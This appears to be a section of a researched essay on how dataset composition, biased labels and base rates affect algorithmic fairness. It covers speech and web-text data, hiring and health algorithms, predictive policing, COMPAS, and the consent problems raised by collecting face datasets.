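New data has a much larger effect for languages that existing systems barely cover. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech collection by Google and African universities and organisations, which own the data. More than 5,000 people described pictures in 19 African languages, and local experts transcribed about 2,340 hours of speech. The researchers fine-tuned three models separately for each language and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The table gives the average word error rate.

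| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 122% | 51% |
| Gemma 3n | 98% | 43% |
| MMS | 51% | 42% |

MMS improved least because it had already been trained on most of these languages. Its starting average also leaves out two languages that it could not transcribe at all, so the table understates its progress. The gains carried over to other collections better than they did in Li and colleagues' experiment. On recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences in six of the languages, Whisper's error rate fell from 105% to 59%. MMS's error rate rose from 36% to 42%, but it had previously been trained on that collection.

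An error rate above 40% is still high. A separate AI model scored Gemma's transcripts on how much of the meaning they preserved, and the average was 0.74 out of 1. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic gave broadly similar scores to a sample of 99 transcripts.

Some failures had causes other than a shortage of recordings. After fine-tuning, Whisper's error rate for Malagasy was 106%, mostly because it kept repeating the same word, while Gemma's was 23% with the same data. Diack and colleagues blame Whisper's design. But in *WaxalNet* (2026), which covers the same 19 languages, two fine-tuned Whisper models got only 5% and 7% of characters wrong in Malagasy, so the training settings are a likelier cause. Accuracy also still varied widely between languages. The best models in *WaxalNet* got 3% of characters wrong in Luganda and 23% in Ikposo.

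### Who disappears when developers filter text

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, most of it from the web. Much of the web is spam, navigation menus and pornography, so developers filter the text before training. These filters can remove some people's writing more often than others'.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a dataset Google made from a 2019 copy of the web. One of its filters deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally drawn up to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers sorted a sample of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual categories. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be deleted. In a sample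 of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with the word "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

Dodge and colleagues could not tell who had written the pages, and thought it would be unethical to guess individual authors' identities. Instead, they estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets from places whose ethnic make-up was known from the census.

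| Estimated dialect | Share of pages the word list removed | Share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

Dropping the word list would not have made the dataset much more inclusive, even though the removal rates are very unequal. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, and restoring them would raise the share of African American English from 0.07% to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage therefore arose earlier, from what people publish on the web, what the copy of the web contained and what the other filters removed. The tweet-based model may also miss African American English in longer and more formal writing. Dodge and colleagues did not train a model with and without the list, so they did not show that the missing pages made any model less fair.

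Developers now often filter pages with software that judges their quality. Some train a small classifier to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia or books, and others ask a language model for a rating. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters of various kinds and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English. A classifier trained to prefer text like Wikipedia will give dialect a lower score, even when the text contains no offensive words.

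Balancing languages is easier than balancing dialects, because software can identify most widely written languages fairly reliably. A common method is to sample each language in proportion to n^α, where n is the amount of text in the language and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a dataset is 99% English and 1% Swahili. With α = 0.5, the Swahili share rises to √1 / (√99 + √1), or about 9%. The model then trains on each Swahili page roughly ten times as often as on each English page. Like any over-sampling, this risks memorisation.

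Developers have worried that training a model on many languages makes it worse in English. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on between 25 and 400 languages. Adding other languages did not necessarily make the models worse in English, nor did adding English necessarily make them worse in other languages, as long as each language had enough text. These models are small by current standards, and many languages do not have enough text.

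### Pictures with captions

Models such as CLIP train on pictures and captions from the web. They learn to match each picture with its caption, and can then choose the best description of a picture from any list. Three studies from 2024 tested different changes to this data: adding more, filtering it less, and balancing it.

Birhane and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared models trained on 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. They showed the models portraits and a list of labels that included "human being", "gorilla" and "criminal". With more data, the models became less likely to choose an ape. The probability of labelling a Black man a criminal rose by 65% in the larger models but fell by 20% in the smaller ones. For a Latino man, it rose by 69% and fell by 47%, respectively. The test is artificial, because few applications offer such a list, but it shows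 that adding data of the same kind can have opposite effects in models of different sizes.

Filtering image-caption pairs by language had a more consistent effect. Developers often keep only pairs with English captions, which raises scores on the standard tests. In *No Filter*, Pouget and colleagues found that this made models worse at recognising things from poorer households and from cultures outside the West, using test pictures that included Dollar Street's photographs of household objects. The loss didn't show up on the standard tests because their pictures are mostly Western. Training first on pairs in all languages and then fine-tuning on English ones improved cultural understanding without lowering the standard scores. This required no new data collection and no record of anyone's group, because developers only had to keep pairs they would otherwise have discarded.

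*CLIP the Bias*, by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, examined how balancing data for gender affects two kinds of bias. A model has a representation bias if it favours one gender in general, for example by matching too many pictures with "man". It has an association bias if it links a gender with something else, such as an occupation. Fine-tuning on balanced data was effective against representation bias but less effective against association bias. Balancing also tended to make models better at classifying pictures but could make them worse at finding the right caption. The weaker effect on associations is consistent with Wang and colleagues' earlier result with photographs of men and women, in which balancing the labelled objects left other clues to gender in place.

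### The people who rate answers

After a language model has learned from the web, developers usually train it further on people's judgements. Raters see two or more answers to the same question and choose the best. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, commonly with the formula

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

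The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. About 40 contractors produced the training judgements for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, so they influenced answers for a much larger public.

Recruiting a wider range of raters changes the scores but cannot make one score suit everyone. Suppose 80% of group X and 20% of group Y prefer answer A. If a tenth of the raters come from Y, 74% of all raters prefer A, and the model learns to give A to everyone. If half come from each group, the model learns no preference between the answers. To serve both groups, the model would need information about the person asking, or it would have to offer both answers.

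PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues (2024), links each rating of a language model's answer to a profile of the person who gave it, so a developer can check how a model's ranking changes with the choice of raters. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects. The participants wrote almost entirely in English, so the dataset leaves out most of the people whom English-only filtering also excludes.

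In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If all the answers a rater can choose from express similar values, a rater with different values cannot show it, and recruiting more such raters will not help. The researchers therefore prompted a model to produce deliberately different answers, which made it easier to learn varied preferences. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in the five countries. The dataset is evidence that developers can record a wider range of preferences, but not that doing so makes decisions about loans or jobs fairer.

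### Language models that judge applicants

Auditors test for discrimination in hiring by giving a model the same CV under different names. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used more than 500 CVs and nine occupations to test three models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%.

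*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a bias in the opposite direction. The researchers asked commercial and open chat models whether to interview an applicant. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and a demand to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because the models could also infer an applicant's group from clues such as the college on the CV.

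The two audits tested different kinds of model on different tasks, so they do not show that the bias reversed over time. Training on human ratings may have made the chat models overcorrect for one kind of discrimination, but neither audit tested this. Both audits also predate the models that employers can buy at the end of 2026.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias without changing the training data. They found one direction in a model's internal representation that separated Black from white applicants, and another that separated women from men. While the model read a CV, they moved its representation to a neutral point along each direction, so that later layers could not use the difference. This usually cut the gap in interview rates to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%, with little loss of ability on other tasks. An employer who rents a model over the internet cannot use this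 method, because it requires access to the model's internals, but can still run the auditors' test on its own vacancies, with its own instructions, before relying on the model's choices.

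## When labels, targets or base rates are the cause

A model can learn to discriminate even from a dataset that includes every group in the right proportions. One cause is label bias, where the labels are systematically wrong for one group or measure something other than what they are meant to measure.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for this care. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions,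 while white patients with the same score had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with equal scores.

The label caused the difference. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients had costs about $1,800 a year lower. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients receive less care because of trouble with transport, work and child care, and that mistrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient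 to have the same costs and get the same score.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and adding Black patients to its training data would not have helped. The added data would have made its predictions of their costs more precise, but those costs understated their needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

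| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of chosen patients who were Black. It also reduced the chosen patients' share of total spending, which matters because the programme is partly meant to save money.

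A more widely quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is not available to a model when it makes its predictions, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

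The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This remedy changed the labels in the training data without adding any patients. The new label may still understate Black patients' needs, because a count of diagnosed conditions misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

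### Wrong labels compared with missing people

Ceccon and colleagues, who deleted disadvantaged groups from seven datasets, also tested label bias. They kept everyone in the training data but changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, for example by recording high-earning women as low earners. They did not change the labels in the test data. The table shows the gap in true positive rates beside the earlier results for deleting the whole group.

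| Prediction | Group | No change | Whole group deleted | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Income | Unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Reoffending | African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Violent crime rate | Not white | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment | Not white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
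| Credit risk | Aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest disease | Women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin disease | Dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In every row, relabelling a fifth of the positives left a gap at least as wide as deleting the whole group did. The damage was generally greatest where the other features revealed who belonged to the group. A model could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so it could learn to miss disease only in women. Ethnicity was much harder to predict from the employment records, and the gap there stayed small because the wrong labels made the model miss more people in both groups.

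Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether a group with slightly biased labels fared better when it was included in the training data or left out. With a fifth of the positives relabelled, the gap was narrower in six of the eight cases when they left the group out. They conclude that hastily adding a disadvantaged group can do its members more harm than good. The difference exceeded the spread between runs only for unmarried people, so the result supports checking the labels first but doesn't justify excluding anyone.

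### Past decisions as labels

An employer rarely knows how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so it may train a model on its past hiring decisions instead. The usual example is Amazon's recruiting tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the tool based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

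By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate male and female applicants for technical jobs alike. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but could not be sure that other clues would not produce the same bias. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, so gender bias was not the only reason to abandon it. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

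Most of the résumés Amazon used came from men. If the labels recorded whom Amazon had hired, adding more résumés from women would have failed for the same reason as equalising the numbers of men and women in the reweighing example. But Dastin does not say which outcome the models learned to predict, so the case is weaker evidence of label bias than people often assume.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) offers another explanation, based on an experiment with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers raised the men's scores by an average of b points, lowered the women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the altered scores. The model had no field for gender, but its inputs included text embeddings (numerical representations of the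 documents' text), which revealed gender almost perfectly.

The researchers then prepared a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. On average, the model should score the male version higher by

−0.64 + 2b × 0.91

points, where 0.91 measures how strongly the changed cues affect the apparent probability that the applicant is a man. With b = 1, the male version gains about 1.2 points. With b = 2.5, a programme that admitted the model's top 20% would have taken almost no women.

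Surprisingly, the −0.64 means that a model trained on the officers' original scores favoured the female version, although the margin of error was almost as large as the effect. Isley and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's original scores once they accounted for qualifications. They think the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that were more common among women, and that the model therefore used gender to infer them. Amazon's models could have penalised the word "women's" for a similar reason even if the company's past decisions had been fair. The remedy would then be to record the missing qualifications.

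### Police records and feedback loops

Police records are a particularly unreliable source of labels, because a crime usually enters them only if an officer sees it or somebody reports it. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated what happens when police in Oakland, California, use such records to decide where to patrol for drug crime.

1. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Drug use was spread fairly evenly.
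2. They compared this with drug arrests in 2010. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.
3. They gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. For each day of 2011, it used earlier recorded crimes to pick the places to patrol.
4. They counted who lived in those places. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black people at about twice the rate for white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.
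5. They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records it used on later days. The algorithm's crime forecasts for the places it had already targeted rose further and further above its forecasts for other places.

Step 5 is a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes the data it learns from next. This can happen even when the records are accurate. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and police normally record 10 offences a week in each, or 12 with extra patrols. One week, by chance, they record 11 in the first district and 10 in the second. If the algorithm sends the extra patrols to the district with the higher count, police will then record 12 offences a week in the first district and 10 in the second, so the patrols will never move. Adding more past records from the second district would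 not stop this for long, because the next patrols would skew the data again.

The survey may not describe Oakland exactly, and people may use drugs away from home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result does not depend on the survey. A more serious limitation is that the 20% increase was an assumption. The study also did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force, as The Markup (2021) pointed out. It therefore shows how the loop can work without measuring how strong it was in any real city.

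Wrong labels also undermine the usual advice to give a model more information. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that learns to predict arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will therefore give the higher risk score to the person who is less likely to offend.

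Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other features, it is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues' advice to measure additional features of each person therefore assumes that the labels are sound. An organisation can seldom check directly whether a feature has these opposing relationships, because it does not observe the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the true outcome when they applied their method to 25,918 real arrests.

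### When base rates differ

Even with perfectly accurate labels, different base rates create the conflict between fairness measures that the bank example showed. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed this in a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value, or precision) is the share of people the model flags who have the outcome. The formula follows from counting people. Suppose a model flags defendants as likely to reoffend, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

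| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will reoffend, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Will not reoffend, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rates differ by a factor of four, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the model catches the same share of reoffenders in each. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping flags just as reliable, the model would have to miss 80% of that group's reoffenders. Better data can reduce this conflict between equally reliable flags and equal false positive rates by making the model more accurate, but including equal numbers of people from each group will not remove it.

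Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, scores cannot be calibrated in each group and also have the same average across groups for people who have the outcome and the same average across groups for people who do not.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. If a group's scores are calibrated, their average equals the base rate p. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. Then

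p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

If two groups have the same x and the same y, they must have the same p. The only exception is a perfect model, for which x is 0 and y is 1, so the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to scores that people assign without a computer.

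Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. If positive predictive values and false negative rates had been equal, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was about two, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders (28%) than of white reoffenders (48%).

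Chouldechova showed how this could affect sentences. If a court gave every defendant rated high-risk 12 months in prison and every defendant rated low-risk none, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more (22% of 12 months) than white defendants who would not reoffend. The gap persisted among people charged with minor offences who had few earlier convictions or arrests, so criminal history alone did not explain it.

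### Whether the base rates are right

The theorem takes the base rates as given, but the recorded rates may themselves reflect injustice. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in group A and half of those in group B. The records will show base rates of 30% and 20%. A model calibrated to arrests will rate group A as more dangerous, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Because the true base rates are equal, the theorem does not rule out a model that meets all three conditions when measured against actual reoffending. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that neither calibration nor equalised odds prevents a model from preserving this kind of bias, since both take the recorded outcome as correct.

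An accurate base rate can also result from injustice. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of disabled people who find it harder to repay loans because employers discriminate against them. Better records would correct the arrest figures but would only confirm the difference in repayment. The lender would still have to decide whether disabled applicants should be disadvantaged because of employers' discrimination.

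Even so, some differences in base rates are real. Some diseases are more common in one sex or age group, and a hospital that ignored this would make worse diagnoses. We have the strongest reason to distrust a base rate when an independent measure conflicts with it, as the drug survey did with Oakland's arrests.

### Remedies other than including more people

An organisation that suspects its labels are biased should compare them with a measure closer to what it wants to predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a measure for choosing between labels before training a full model. The researchers took a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients and labelled them by total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The sample was only 3% of the available data but was enough to identify the least biased label.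 The method can compare only labels that somebody has recorded, so Amazon could not have used it to find out how well rejected applicants would have performed.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a validity test for models trained on stand-in outcomes. If a model fails, its developers should reconsider what they are predicting, even if the model does well on fairness measures. It makes sense to test validity before fairness, because a model that predicts arrests with equal error rates across groups may still predict crime with unequal ones.

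Where no better label exists, an organisation can restrict the model's inputs. Isley and colleagues first removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the applications, but a model could still often predict gender from the remaining text (an AUC of 0.81). They then worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant criteria, such as grades and work experience, and used a language model to score every application on each. A model trained on those scores showed almost no bias between the male and female versions, even when its training labels were heavily biased. It also selected stronger applicants, as judged by the officers' original scores, than models trained on the embeddings.

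The method works less well when the bias operates through a legitimate criterion. When the researchers altered the labels to favour graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected applicants fell as the bias grew. Drawing up a list of criteria also takes a lot of expert time, and the researchers have tested the method on only one programme.

Sometimes it is better to correct the model by using the sensitive attribute. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a risk score that relied on family history, which the records captured less completely for Black patients. The version that ignored race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the people in the top half of predicted risk when the score ignored race, and 74.4% when it adjusted for race. But an adjustment can also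 do harm. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that critics in the United Kingdom have questioned an ethnicity adjustment in kidney tests because it could affect which Black patients qualify for specialist care or a transplant.

Setting different thresholds for different groups can equalise one error rate without retraining the model. Chouldechova thought this desirable in some uses, even though a flag would then mean something different in each group. She warned that error rates can be equal overall but unequal within subgroups, such as people with few earlier offences. A threshold change is easy to reverse, and British police chiefs reversed one for face searches.

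Many organisations leave the final decision to a person, but the evidence that this corrects bias is weak. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias.

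Doctors using the health-cost algorithm could consider patients' records before enrolling them, but the share of Black patients they enrolled was only slightly higher than random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced (19.2% versus 18.3%). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists several mistaken assumptions about human overseers, including that they know what to do and are able to do it.

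The remaining option is not to use the model. Kusner and Loftus see a warning sign when ethnic origin influences nearly all the available information, and argue that a more accurate model would not solve many of the ethical problems of predictive policing. Amsterdam chose this option after working for several years on Smart Check, a model for detecting welfare fraud. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the model calculated a risk score from municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income and earlier claims. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city revised the model after tests revealed bias, then tried it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped it.

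Dropping a model does not guarantee fairer decisions, since the people who made those decisions before may have been just as biased. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to human judgements. An organisation needs to compare the model's errors with those of whatever would replace it. For fraud checks, one alternative is to choose applications at random, which gives every group the same chance of investigation but finds less fraud if the model's scores predict fraud better than chance.

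## What inclusion can cost the people included

Where a group's absence from the data does cause errors, its members are best placed to supply the missing examples. Companies and governments have often treated these groups badly, and collecting their data can infringe the rights that inclusion should protect. Three cases from 2018 and 2019 show how this happens. In each, a company wanted software that worked better on the faces of people with darker skin.

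### Photographs taken for another purpose

IBM released the Diversity in Faces dataset in January 2019, about a year after *Gender Shades* exposed errors in IBM's gender classifier. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) compared eight existing face datasets and found that in six of them more than 80% of the people had lighter skin. They thought age, gender and skin colour were too few categories to describe how faces differ, so they measured about 970,000 faces in ten ways, including the distances between features, symmetry and skin colour, to let other researchers check how varied their own datasets were.

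The pictures came from 100 million photographs released in 2014 by Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr. The IBM researchers chose this source partly because many of the photographs had Creative Commons licences, which let others copy them without paying. The photographer grants the licence, and the people in the picture have no say. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported that those people had not consented and that many of the photographers had never imagined this use. Jessamyn West, who had taken 15 of the pictures, worried less about her own photographs than about "mission creep", in which permission given for one purpose is used for another.

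IBM replied that the dataset was for research into fairness, that only verified researchers could have it, and that anyone could ask to be removed. But photographers who wanted pictures removed had to send IBM links to them, and IBM had not published the usernames of the photographers whose pictures it used. Price (2019) pointed out in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* that people could easily fail to discover that their pictures were in the dataset.

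The people in the pictures had even less chance of finding out. According to *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), the dataset contained 24 pictures by Tim Janecyk, who photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago. He did not know most of their names, so he could not have told them that IBM had measured their faces.

In 2020 Janecyk and another Illinois photographer, Steven Vance, used the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act to sue IBM and four companies that they accused of obtaining the dataset. Google (2024) explained in a court filing that the Act requires a company to get a person's written release before it obtains a scan of their face geometry. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

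| Company | How the case ended |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Judgment for the company, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Judgment for the company, October 2022 |
| IBM | Permanently withdrawn, May 2023 |
| FaceFirst | Permanently withdrawn, October 2023 |
| Google | Settled on undisclosed terms, October 2025 |

Microsoft and Amazon won mainly because the Act covers only conduct in Illinois, and too little of their conduct took place there. According to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*, the Microsoft court thought that even storing encrypted pieces of the dataset on an Illinois server would not have been enough. Neither company had used the data to improve its products. At Microsoft, a contractor who wanted passport-style pictures and an intern who wanted several pictures of each person both found the dataset unsuitable.

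The claim against Google lasted longer. The judge dismissed it in March 2024 but let the photographers amend it. That December, she let them pursue claims that Google had lacked consent and had unjustly enriched itself, but not the claim that it had illegally profited from their data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024). She had warned at the hearing that the case would be over if nothing important had happened in Illinois, Courthouse News' *After setbacks, Google privacy suit moves forward* reports. The parties settled before that question was resolved, in October 2025 according to MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025).

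None of the five cases produced a ruling on whether IBM had needed the consent of the people it measured. Whether the Act protected them depended on where they lived and where the companies' staff and servers were, although EU law restricts the use of sensitive data more broadly. The benefit from this intrusion also seems small. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, lists two fairness studies that used Diversity in Faces. It may have missed others, but IBM announced in 2020 that it planned to stop working on facial recognition.

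### Face scans for gift cards

Asking people directly avoids IBM's mistake only if they understand the request. In 2019 Google hired contractors through the staffing agency Randstad to record people's faces for the Pixel 4 phone's face-unlock feature. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* quotes an email in which Google executives said the aim was "a fair and secure feature" for different skin tones and face shapes.

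That October, the New York Daily News published former workers' accounts of how they got the scans. They had offered people a $5 gift card, described the scan as a "selfie game" or a survey, and pressed them to sign a consent form without reading it, according to a Guardian article quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). Several sources told the newspaper that Randstad had sent teams to Atlanta to look for homeless Black people. One former contractor said this was because homeless people were the least likely to talk to the media.

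Reports differ on who gave that instruction. Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019) says that some workers attributed it to Google managers. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Contractors Reportedly Targeted Homeless People For Pixel 4 Facial Recognition*, says that Google did not necessarily know homeless people were being targeted, although a manager had reportedly asked for people with darker skin. Google suspended the programme. In November it admitted that the project had violated company policy, according to The Star's *Google admits 'dark skin' face scan project violated internal policy* (2019). The detailed allegations come from one newspaper's sources, but Google's admission makes them hard to dismiss.

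A signature obtained in this way is not informed consent. The scans might also have benefited Black customers who bought a Pixel 4, but the homeless people scanned in Atlanta were unlikely to own one. The AI Now Institute connects the case with "predatory inclusion", the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good.

### A government that offers its citizens' faces

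In Zimbabwe, the state made the decision to share people's data. President Mnangagwa's delegation signed several agreements on a visit to China in April 2018, and the public learned few details of them. One was with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a mass facial recognition project to strengthen policing and security, according to the *Digest* (2018) of MISA Zimbabwe, a media freedom organisation.

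CloudWalk wanted data as well as a customer. Its chief executive, Yao, said that technology for Asian faces differed considerably from technology for Black faces, and that the company would need enough data to adapt. Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* reports that Zimbabwe was to share a database of millions of faces. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) says that the deal allowed CloudWalk to train its algorithms on citizens' data. Beijing called the arrangement "win-win", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Exporting Repression* describes it as part of a policy of using developing countries as laboratories for surveillance technology.

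It is unclear how much data CloudWalk received. In May 2018 the company was still training on pictures it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Four years later, the headline of Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* said the company had the face data, but the article described the company as still getting closer to a database of all registered voters.

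The case is therefore better evidence of what a government was willing to trade than of how the trade affected accuracy. But the terms alone are troubling, because CloudWalk would build the infrastructure in return for access to voters' faces, and people can hardly refuse to be in such a database if they want to vote. If the training made error rates fairer, it would also increase the risk to the people included, because the police could identify them more easily at a protest or an opposition meeting.

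### The argument against inclusion

Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, made this objection before any of the three projects. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), he accepts that facial recognition software often fails on Black faces because its training data is unrepresentative, and he supports the aim of removing bias in the abstract. But he asks who would benefit from systems that reliably identify Black people.

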